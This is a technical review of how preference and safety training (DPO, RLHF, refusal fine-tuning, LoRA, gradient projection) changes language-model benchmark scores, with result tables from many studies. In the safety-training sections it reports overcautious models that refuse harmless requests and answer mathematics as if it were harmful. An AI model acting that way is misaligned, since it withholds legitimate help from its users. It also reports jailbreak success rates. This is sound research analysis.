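If $g$ is (3, 4) and the only protected direction is (1, 0), the projected gradient is (0, 4). For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the loss on a protected set changes by about $\langle g_{\mathrm{ref}}, \Delta\rangle$, where $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is that set's gradient. The projection makes this inner product zero. It also removes overlap that would have helped, since a safety update can sometimes improve a protected skill. The guarantee holds only for small steps and the chosen examples.

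Sun and colleagues compared the method with several other remedies, using 10,000 safety examples. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after DPO. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests.

| Training | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.3 | 71.1 | 56.6 |
| DPO | 41.2 | 66.2 | 97.7 |
| DPO, merged with the starting model | 63.4 | 70.4 | 73.2 |
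| DPO with LoRA | 59.0 | 69.6 | 87.4 |
| DPO with 10,000 general preference pairs | 64.5 | 71.4 | 57.3 |
| DPO with projection | 63.8 | 71.6 | 85.9 |

Projection was clearly better than merging here. Both recovered about 86 percent of the lost instruction following, but projection kept 71 percent of the safety gain and merging kept only 40 percent. Adding general preference pairs restored the capability scores by undoing almost all of the safety training. LoRA did fairly well in this comparison, but when supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, its IFEval score fell to 16.8, compared with 43.3 for full training.

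The paper's headline figure is less informative. For Qwen2.5 7B trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, the paper reports that projection raised the average gain from 33.98 to 42.74 percent. This gain is the average of the relative changes on ten benchmarks, so a single benchmark with a very low score can dominate it. About 86 percent of the improvement comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, on which the model scored 0.53 percent without projection and 3.03 percent with it.

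How well projection preserves capability depends heavily on which examples are protected. In a DPO test on the same Qwen model, protecting only helpfulness left the SimpleQA score at 1.94 percent, while protecting only truthfulness restored it to 3.17 percent. Directions computed only once gave no protection on that test. Projection also lengthened a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, although mixing in general data took longer, at 4 hours 5 minutes. Sun and colleagues tested SFT and DPO but not PPO.

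### Training on the model's own answers

A model may forget less when it learns from answers it has just written (on-policy data) than from answers from another source. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained some models with supervised fine-tuning and others with GRPO, using dozens of training settings, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on these benchmarks hardly changed, while the supervised models' scores fell substantially.

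Shenfeld and colleagues propose a law to explain this. The amount of forgetting depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ on the new task's prompts, whatever the training method:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx f\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]\Big)$$

They first tested the law on a small network that was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58 percent. For the language models, KL explained 71 percent.

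The digit task also shows why reinforcement learning moves the model less. Suppose the network sees an even digit and gives "0" a probability of 50 percent, "8" 10 percent and odd digits 40 percent. Reinforcement learning rewards any even answer, so the network can drop the odd digits and keep "0" and "8" in the same proportion. The KL divergence of the new behavior from the old is then $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats. Supervised labels that always say "8" would be equally correct but would require a move of $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with a right-or-wrong reward, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the closest policy that is always right. (The proof puts the two models in the opposite order inside the KL divergence. That version explained 93 percent of the forgetting in the digit task.)

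The strongest support for the law is an experiment in which the team worked out the correct labels that required the smallest KL change and used them for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage doesn't come from the algorithm itself.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in that it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this affects forgetting by comparing four methods on the science questions. GRPO and a version that learned only from correct answers caused little forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a relative of DPO that also learns from fixed pairs, caused more. Forgetting depended on whether the model trained on its own current answers.

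*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage to on-policy data. Supervised training on answers from the initial model alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of every epoch reduced forgetting substantially and takes less compute than generating them at every step.

RLHF can cause forgetting even though PPO uses on-policy data. InstructGPT's PPO stage was on-policy and had a KL penalty, yet the resulting model scored 14 points below OpenAI's SFT model on SQuADv2. This is probably partly because a learned reward, unlike a right-or-wrong one, can nearly always go slightly higher, so the model keeps drifting. OpenAI also tried a very large KL coefficient, which didn't fix the problem. This suggests that movement on the training prompts isn't the only cause of forgetting. Training on fixed pairs isn't always harmful, since DPO caused much less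 forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in Thede and colleagues' tests.

For DPO, a sensible experiment is to have the current model write new answers at each epoch and have a reward model or a judge rank them. This requires extra generation and labeling. Kutalev and Markoff's best DPO model was trained on the SFT model's own answers, though on far fewer pairs than the others.

### What to try first

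The developer should first go back to the last checkpoint that passed the benchmark test and keep it as a fallback. More work is worthwhile only if the held-out preference score was still rising when the benchmarks fell. In the invented run described earlier, that score had already peaked by step 400, so there was nothing more to gain. The developer should also check that the benchmark decline didn't occur earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

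If there is more to gain, it makes sense to start with the remedies that take the least compute. Averaging a later checkpoint with the SFT model needs no further training, only evaluation. Filtering the preference pairs takes one pass over the data and a new, shorter run. Mixing in general text suits a broad loss of capability, while projection suits the loss of a specific skill for which the developer has a few hundred examples. A developer using DPO on answers from other models has good reason to try training on the model's own answers early.

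Each new run should change only one setting. If the developer filters the data and raises the KL coefficient together, nobody can tell which change helped. A run that changes the KL coefficient or the data mixture can start from the saved checkpoint, but a run with new preference pairs has to start from the SFT model, because the old pairs have already affected the checkpoint. A small improvement needs a second run with a different random seed to confirm it.

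Runs must be compared at equal preference gain, because any change that slows training will reduce the alignment tax. Suppose the held-out reward in the invented run had kept rising, from 1.1 at step 400 to 1.5 at step 700, while the loss on GSM8K grew from 0.5 to 4.8 points. A new run with general text mixed in ends with a reward of 1.1 and a loss of 0.4 points. The original run had the same reward at step 400, so the added text reduced the loss by only 0.1 points at equal gain. Comparing the new run with step 700 would make the text appear to have removed nearly the whole tax. If the new run instead reached a reward of 1.5 with a loss of 1.5 points, its loss would be 3.3 points smaller than the original run's at the same reward.

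Two checkpoints rarely have the same preference gain, so it helps to plot capability loss against preference gain for several checkpoints from each run. Kim and colleagues made this kind of comparison by running each method with five strengths of DPO's KL constraint, from 0.01 to 0.5. If one method has a lower capability loss at every level of gain, the developer can adopt it. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much preference gain the product needs.

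## What preference training has cost on general benchmarks

Published measurements of the alignment tax range from a loss of nearly 18 points on a reading test to gains on almost every test the researchers tried. Much of this spread comes from the choice of reference model. Some recent studies start from a finished chat model, so they measure only the effect of a further round of training.

### The first results, in 2022 and 2023

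InstructGPT is the best-known case of a large alignment tax. The table shows how many points the model trained with plain PPO dropped from GPT-3, its base model, at each of the three sizes OpenAI built. All prompts included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| French to English | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |
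| HellaSwag | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The largest model lost the most on every test. SQuADv2, DROP and HellaSwag each have about 10,000 questions or more, so the sampling error of each difference is below one point even without pairing the models' results by question. Only the 6-billion-parameter model's small drop on HellaSwag could easily be chance. The translation test has 1,500 sentences, and Ouyang and colleagues give no error for it because their scoring software didn't report one.

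The large PPO model got worse on only some benchmarks. It gained 9.7 points on RTE, a test of judging whether a statement follows from a passage, and its score for classifying the sentiment of film reviews didn't change. It lost 9.4 points on QuAC, in which each text comes with a series of questions. RTE has only 277 questions, so the gain there is about 2.4 standard errors and is much weaker evidence than the losses on the large tests.

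The scores OpenAI published allow only a rough estimate of how these losses split between the two training stages. PPO started from SFT models that had trained for two passes over the human-written answers, with some pretraining text mixed in, and OpenAI didn't publish benchmark scores for those models. The SFT models it did publish scores for had trained for 16 passes. On HellaSwag, the largest of these scored 74.1, below both GPT-3 (79.1) and the PPO model (75.9), so using it as the starting point would make the preference stage look like a gain.

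Anthropic reported a different pattern the same year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared RLHF models with their base models on seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Small models got worse on average. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models when the prompt had no worked examples, except on TriviaQA, and about equally well when it did. The results appear as plots, so the exact size of any change is hard to read.

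Worked examples mattered because a base model often doesn't answer in the expected form without them. RLHF trains the model to use that form, which raises its score on prompts without examples. When the prompt included examples, the large RLHF models' advantage over their base models disappeared, so the gain probably came from better elicitation rather than new ability. Users still benefit, because they rarely write worked examples.

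Bai and colleagues also applied RLHF on ordinary conversations to models already trained on Python code, and the models' HumanEval scores rose. They suggest this happened because the models had become better at following instructions in general. They warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

The two companies' large models moved in opposite directions on HellaSwag. Anthropic didn't mix in pretraining text, and the InstructGPT scores above are for plain PPO, so mixing doesn't explain either result. But the training differed in other ways. Anthropic skipped supervised training on human-written answers and used reward models of up to 52 billion parameters, while OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every model. Anthropic's seven tests also left out translation and long reading passages, where InstructGPT lost the most.

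OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) compared GPT-4 with its base model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average score was 73.7 percent before post-training and 74.0 percent after it, so OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability. Scores on individual exams changed much more. AP Chemistry, an American school exam, rose from 58.3 to 71.7 percent, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0 to 76.7 percent.

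Many of these changes could be due to chance, because each exam has only a few dozen questions. The changes have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points across the 28 exams, so their average has a standard error of 1.3 points. The result is compatible with a true loss of about two points or a gain of almost three.

The report found a clearer decline in calibration. On part of MMLU, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy (the expected calibration error) rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after PPO, or from less than one percentage point to about seven. A benchmark that records only right and wrong answers would not detect this.

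### What each training stage contributes

*Fixing It in Post* (2025) gives scores for the base, SFT and DPO models side by side, so we can separate the effects of each stage. The base model is Llama 3.1 8B, and the table shows the version trained with SFT on the Tülu instruction data and then DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data.

| Benchmark | Base | SFT | DPO | Tax against base | Tax against SFT |
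|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.03 | 62.90 | 62.09 | 2.94 | 0.81 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.71 | 28.73 | 29.75 | 2.96 | −1.02 |
| HumanEval | 34.76 | 58.54 | 56.10 | −21.34 | 2.44 |
| HumanEval+ | 28.66 | 45.37 | 42.76 | −14.10 | 2.61 |

On three of the four benchmarks, whether the final model shows a loss or a gain depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It scores much higher than the base model on coding but lower on knowledge. During the preference stage alone, its coding score falls slightly and its knowledge score hardly changes.

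The study repeated this with the same preference data but two other sets of instruction data, SmolTalk and a mixture called TuluTalk. DPO lowered HumanEval+ in all three cases, by 2.6 to 3.7 points. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so none of these drops is convincing on its own, and they aren't independent evidence because the three models answered the same problems. MMLU fell by 0.8 and 1.3 points in two cases and rose by 0.4 in the third. If 8 percent of answers changed, the standard error of each difference is about 0.24 points, so the two falls are probably real.

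Supervised fine-tuning hurt scores on the knowledge tests more than DPO did. It lowered MMLU-Pro scores by 1.0 to 4.0 points, and DPO then recovered about one point in every case.

In March 2026, Thede and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on a larger scale. They adapted seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, to law or medicine. They trained some versions on 60,000 supervised examples and others on 126,000 preference pairs. CapTrack expresses each change relative to the score of the chat model as originally released, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as a loss of 10 percent rather than 5 points.

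Supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than DPO, but its learning rate was five times as high. The team repeated the comparison with the same learning rate, amount of data, mix of subjects and batch size for both methods. Supervised fine-tuning lost 12.7 percent on average and DPO lost 2.7 percent, close to the 2.4 percent in the original DPO runs. All results were averages over three evaluation runs. Some of the measures rely on a language model as judge, but changing the judge typically moved those results by only about one percentage point, too little to explain the ten-point gap.

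The 12.7 percent is an average that covers behavior as well as skills. Some of CapTrack's 52 measures track answer length or how often the model uses tables and bullet points. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, the Gemma models' verbosity fell by 39 percent, which counts as forgetting even though many lawyers might prefer shorter answers. DPO still did less damage when only skills are considered. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on knowledge, mathematics and code by 11.3 percent for the Gemma models and 4.3 percent for the Llama models, while DPO left these skills largely intact. On reasoning, the Llama models lost 8.2 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2 percent after DPO.

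These figures may understate how much a first round of preference training lowers benchmark scores. Developers had already trained these chat models on human preferences, so the reference score already reflects any damage from that training. Thede and colleagues measured what happens when a law firm or a hospital adapts a finished model, which is common but differs from building a chat model from a base model.

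Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning recovered some of the losses. The Llama models' instruction following was down 13.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning, but only 1.7 percent after DPO. *StatLLaMA* (2026) reports the same effect in a model specialized in statistics. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the GSM8K and ARC scores of two versions of the model, and DPO substantially restored them. Skills that return this easily were probably suppressed rather than lost. A developer who measures only the preference stage may therefore see a negative tax, because that stage is repairing earlier damage.

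### Gains in mathematics and losses in cultural knowledge

Harmon and colleagues looked at which subjects post-training affects. In each of their nearly 30 pairs of models, they compared a post-trained model with the checkpoint from which its post-training started. They used 12 benchmarks and sorted their nearly 100 subdivisions into nine groups, including mathematics, logic, culture and science.

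| Training | Example | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on one field | Qwen2.5-Coder | low to moderate | low |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Llama 3.1 | low to moderate, highest in culture and knowledge | moderate, mostly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B | low, but higher in culture and knowledge | moderate to high in mathematics and logic |
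| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | LIMO | low | low |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | OpenThinker3 | varies | varies |

The second row is the closest to ordinary RLHF, but the study treats everything between the base model and the released chat model as one step, so it can't show whether supervised fine-tuning or preference training caused the losses in culture and knowledge. The size of those losses is also uncertain because of the problems with guessing and answer extraction described earlier.

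Harmon and colleagues read many of the answers and concluded that much of the gain came from better instruction following, as seems to have happened at Anthropic. A base model may be able to solve an equation but fail to give its answer in the required form. Better instruction following can't raise scores in the same way on questions about cultural facts, such as who painted a picture, because those scores depend on whether the model recalls the fact. This could explain why the losses are easier to see on those questions, although the study didn't test it.

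The forgetting was milder than earlier research suggests. Harmon and colleagues cite one study that found a drop of about 10 percent on MMLU after fine-tuning models on a series of tasks, and another that found about 2 percent after combining supervised fine-tuning with DPO. They argue that such experiments use artificial training sequences, and that developers' actual pipelines cause less forgetting.

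### Losses in other languages

After training on legal data, the largest model in CapTrack, Qwen3-Next 80B, scored 0.4 percent higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7 percent higher on IFEval, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4 percent. The two gains could easily be noise, since CapTrack uses only a subset of the items in large benchmarks, but the language loss is far too large to be noise.

This example is about legal post-training in general, so it isn't evidence against preference training in particular. But Thede and colleagues also found losses of around 9 percent in other languages after DPO, which hardly affected knowledge or reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning caused a loss of up to 29.4 percent in the Llama models. The Gemma models kept almost all of their language skills, and model size made no consistent difference.

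### Different preference data, different results

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that the data matters. It trained SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on several preference datasets. Every version started from the same SFT model, so the differences come from DPO and the data.

| Preference data | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
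|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 46.84 | 49.46 | 48.89 |
| Tülu | 48.84 | 49.49 | 50.94 |
| ORPO | 48.98 | 49.63 | 49.32 |
| UltraFeedback | 47.99 | 48.65 | 48.98 |
| HelpSteer | 48.07 | 48.50 | 46.84 |
| Code preferences | 44.98 | 47.47 | 46.84 |
| The researchers' own mixture | 50.14 | 49.89 | 50.48 |

DPO lowered the model's GSM8K score by nearly two points or raised it by more than three, depending on the dataset. If 8 percent of GSM8K answers change, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so the largest changes are probably real and those of about one point may be chance. The two-point drop on MMLU after training on the code dataset is many times its standard error. With the same dataset, the number of HumanEval problems solved rose from two to four out of 164, which is too small a change to count as an improvement.

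The drop also depends on the starting model. When Kim and colleagues used all of Anthropic's harmlessness data, their Llama model lost 5.4 points and their Qwen model lost only 1.5. Both models had already gone through their developers' post-training, as in CapTrack.

The Llama model's loss of 5.4 points is about 7 percent of its starting average of 76.9, much more than the same family of models lost from DPO in CapTrack. One difference is the data, which Anthropic collected in 2022 and whose preferred answers average 79 tokens, according to measurements in Amazon's Rufus-Air report. Preferred answers average 1,055 tokens in Arena Human Preference, a dataset built from a public site where people compare chatbots. A modern model trained on answers as short as those in Anthropic's data may stop writing out its working on mathematics problems. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, and differences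 in training settings could also explain part of the gap.

### Recipes that report each stage

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for each stage of a complete post-training recipe. The recipe starts from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any token. Its eight stages begin with supervised fine-tuning, continue with reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent work, and end with RLHF. The team put RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest to exploit and they wanted to limit how long the model trained against it.

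This order helps isolate how much RLHF lowers benchmark scores. The reference is the checkpoint from the previous stage, and the last stage uses only conversation prompts, with no mathematics or code that could offset a drop. The reward is the score from an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, minus a penalty for excessive length.

In the first attempts, training on all the prompts in Anthropic's dataset noticeably damaged other skills, especially coding and instruction following. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose only slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues think the reward model couldn't reliably score answers to HelpSteer3's more complex requests. They don't give figures for these failed runs.

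The final run again used Anthropic's prompts, but only those from records with no missing, empty or otherwise broken answers. The filter reduced the dataset from 112,052 records to 75,815. This stage doesn't train on the recorded answers, so the filter presumably helped because records with broken answers also tend to have poor prompts. Without a published comparison, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the filter.

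| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0 | 83.75 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Seal-0 (web search) | 54.0 | 51.4 |

The Arena-Hard scores, which are win rates judged by a language model, show a large gain in the open-ended quality that RLHF targeted. The drops on AIME 2024 and Seal-0 were small. The AIME 2024 drop equals less than half of one of its 30 problems. The Seal-0 drop equals about three of its 111 questions, which is well within sampling error. Chang and colleagues caution against attributing the Seal-0 drop to a single stage, but RLHF was the only stage between the two Seal-0 scores.

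The team gives less evidence about coding, the skill that had suffered in the failed run. The model scored 67.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified before the last two stages and 65.6 percent after them. This drop of 11 tasks out of 500 is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 3 points without pairing results by task, so a real loss of several points could go undetected.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench (recent programming contest problems) fell during the last two of four post-training stages. These scores were measured in thinking mode, in which Qwen3 reasons at length before it answers. One of the two stages used supervised training to add a mode without long reasoning, and the other used reinforcement learning on a broad range of general tasks. The developers accepted the loss in exchange for greater versatility.

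The finished Qwen3-32B still scored 81.4 on AIME 2024 and 65.7 on LiveCodeBench, close to OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a drop of a few points on that test is weak evidence by itself. The drop is also little evidence about preference training specifically, because the two stages mixed supervised training with several kinds of reward.

Reports like these probably understate the typical tax, because companies publish results for the run they released, and they usually chose that run because its scores had not dropped much. The Rufus-Air team is unusual in also describing the runs it rejected. Without that description, readers would not learn that the last stage, which barely lowered scores in the released run, had caused visible damage with slightly different prompts.

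### Why the results disagree

In the recent studies, the preference stage usually moves scores on broad English-language benchmarks by no more than about two or three points in either direction. Supervised fine-tuning often lowers them more. Preference training can still cause drops of five points or more, as Kim and colleagues found with the Llama model, so a developer can't assume it is harmless. But the drops reported for InstructGPT in 2022 are a poor guide to what a current recipe will do.

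Model size doesn't reliably predict how much capability a model loses in preference training. Anthropic's small models lost capability, but its large ones didn't. InstructGPT's largest model lost the most, and its middle-sized model lost the least on all four tests. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forget less, although their text and one figure caption contradict each other on whether larger models also gain more. Thede and colleagues saw no consistent effect of size. A developer therefore can't assume that a full-sized model will do at least as well as a small trial model.

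The amount of training also differs between studies, and a short run tends to show a smaller tax than a long one. Few studies account for this by comparing models at equal preference gain, and some don't measure preference at all.

Mathematics and code in the training mixture can also mask a loss of ability elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains on 40,000 pairs of conversational answers and 10,000 pairs of worked mathematics. On their own, the conversational pairs would lower the GSM8K score by 3 points and the mathematics pairs would raise it by 4. The developer sees a gain of 1 point and concludes that preference training does not reduce general ability. But the conversational pairs may have weakened translation or factual recall just as much, and the mixture contains no data to restore those skills.

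In *Fixing It in Post*, DPO on the Tülu preference data significantly improved the Tülu model's MATH score, but its GSM8K score fell slightly and its coding scores declined. It is odd for the MATH score to rise while the GSM8K score falls if both measure mathematical skill, which suggests that the data helped with one style of problem more than with mathematics in general.

A developer can check for a hidden loss by training a second model without the mathematics and code pairs and comparing the two models on every benchmark. If the second model scores lower on GSM8K and HumanEval, the extra pairs were offsetting a loss.

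## What safety training has cost in reasoning

Preference data usually trains a model both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, so a drop in benchmark scores after training on the mixture doesn't show which kind of data caused it. When Kim and colleagues trained on the two kinds separately, harmlessness data lowered their Llama model's scores about as much as helpfulness data did, and lowered their Qwen model's scores less than helpfulness data did. The largest drops that researchers attribute to safety training come from a different setting, teaching refusal to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

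### Refusal training on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built from the same Qwen model. Learning to reason had made all three more likely to give harmful answers. The researchers fine-tuned each model for five passes through 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, using one of two datasets. SafeChain includes a long and varied chain of reasoning before each response, while DirectRefusal always uses the same sentence as its reasoning, "I should not answer this question!"

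The table shows the results for the model s1.1-32B. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

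DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse on all three tests than before it learned to reason. The drop on MATH-500 is 214 problems out of 500, far too many to be chance. The SafeChain losses are less certain, at 14 of 198 questions on GPQA (about 1.4 standard errors without pairing) and three problems on AIME. SafeChain also didn't always make a model safer. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

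A model that sees the same one-sentence thought in every training example may learn to think in one sentence about everything, including mathematics. Huang and colleagues didn't count how many of the wrong answers were refusals or skipped the reasoning, so their scores can't distinguish lost ability from changed behavior. They also used only supervised fine-tuning and warn that the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, so the result is indirect evidence about RLHF.

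### Refusals in the model's own words

Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of one of the three models, a DeepSeek model, by only one point. Huang and colleagues suggested that the drop was small because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so they resembled what the trained model would have written itself.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on the smaller s1.1-7B. Training on DirectRefusal reproduced the loss, lowering the model's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. When they instead had the model rewrite the same reasoning and refusals in its own words and trained it on the result, it averaged 48.7 percent. The share of safe answers on three tests of harmful requests was 96.3 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for the original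 data. Rewriting raised the reasoning average by 30.2 points with DirectRefusal and 21.2 points with R1-ACT, whose reasoning follows a fixed three-step structure, but by only 3.4 points with STAR-1, whose reasoning is more varied. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also trains models on safety data they generate themselves, and reports a good balance of safety and reasoning.

These results fit the earlier evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own answers. But rewriting also breaks up the repeated sentence, and it helped most where the original data was most repetitive. Having a different model do the rewriting would show which change matters. Xie and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models' mathematics answers shared little wording with the original model's, which they attribute to repeated safety phrases. If they are right, part of the "reasoning loss" is the model responding to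 mathematics problems as if they were harmful requests.

### Safety training with small updates

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller losses with LoRA than with training all the weights. It tested ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B after supervised training on 4,000 refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

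| Training | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 45.8% | 68.6% | 18.3% |
| All weights, refusals only | 9.3% | 32.6% | 66.3% | 0.05% |
| All weights, refusals and general data | 63.4% | 42.0% | 64.6% | 15.3% |
| LoRA, refusals only | 53.5% | 45.6% | 68.4% | 0.45% |

The MMLU score of 9.3 percent is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so lost knowledge can't explain it. The model must have stopped giving usable answers to most questions. Mou and colleagues read some of the outputs and found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests.

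LoRA kept every capability score in the table within about a point of the original. The loss was larger for a Mistral model, which dropped 3.5 points on MMLU. Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's protection to the direction of its weight updates, which overlapped very little with the directions that the original weights use most. The updates from full training overlapped with them much more.

Unlike Mou and colleagues, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested reasoning models, in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, using rank-1 LoRA. The models became about as safe as with full training and kept most of their reasoning performance. But they also report that LoRA is no longer effective on ordinary chat models, where Mou and colleagues found it worked well. The results may differ because the two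 teams measured different skills. Xue and Mirzasoleiman wanted to preserve instruction following, while Mou and colleagues mostly tested knowledge, mathematics and code. In the gradient-projection experiments described earlier, LoRA also preserved knowledge (MMLU) much better than instruction following (IFEval).

A low tax can also mean that the training did very little. When Xie and colleagues used a memory-saving form of LoRA with the original DirectRefusal data, reasoning did not change, but the share of safe answers also stayed at 38.3 percent. With the rewritten data, the same method raised that share to 98.7 percent without a measurable loss in reasoning.

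### Reinforcement learning with a safety reward

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, provide evidence from a setup closer to RLHF. As baselines for their method, they trained DeepSeek reasoning models with PPO and GRPO, using a reward based on whether each response was safe. The table gives the average score on AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU.

| Model size | Before | PPO | GRPO | Supervised training on STAR-1 |
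|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 62.1 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 72.2 | 72.5 | 68.7 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the average benchmark score by 0.9 to 3.8 points. One AIME problem moves the average by 0.7 points, so the smaller drops could easily be chance. GRPO lowered MMLU scores by 3.1 to 4.7 points across the three model sizes, which is harder to attribute to chance. Supervised training on STAR-1 lowered the average slightly more than reinforcement learning did, but far less than the 17 points s1.1-7B lost after the same training in Xie and colleagues' tests. The starting model and the evaluation settings probably matter at least as much as the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning.

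*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a broader range of behavior than refusal. A language model wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation tests one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and comes with criteria for a good answer. The team replaced 5 percent of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount on the ordinary mixture alone.

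The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate alignment evaluations and averaged 9.1 points higher across all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. When the team trained on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly, so the gains came from the reward rather than the topics. Scores didn't fall on any of the four capability tests they report.

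| Benchmark | Ordinary mixture | With beneficial traits | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 71.5 | 76.2 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

This is good evidence that safety training need not reduce reasoning. However, the comparison is with another trained model rather than the checkpoint before training, so it measures only the effect of swapping in the new data. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so the apparent gains in science and coding are less certain than the absence of a large loss.

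### A geometric account of the cost

Young's theory, which treats safety and each skill as directions in a model's activations, offers a possible reason why some skills suffer more than others. With several skills, the tax rate is

$$\tau = \|P_C v\|^2,$$

where $v$ is the safety direction, with length one, and $P_C$ projects it onto the subspace that the skill directions span. With a single skill at an angle $\alpha$ to safety, this is $\cos^2\alpha$. If training must leave the skill unchanged, it can use only the part of $v$ outside that subspace, so the safety gain shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\tau}$ of what an unrestricted update of the same size would achieve.

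| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with the skill held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 100% |
| 60° | 0.25 | 87% |
| 30° | 0.75 | 50% |

Two perpendicular skills, each at 60 degrees to safety, give a combined rate of 0.5 and leave 71 percent of the gain. If the skill directions overlap, the rates can't simply be added.

A loss requires an angle above 90 degrees. The rate does not depend on the sign of the cosine, so none of the angles in this table implies a loss. Young describes a rate near 1 as a nearly one-to-one loss, but by the theory's formula this is true only when the directions are nearly opposite.

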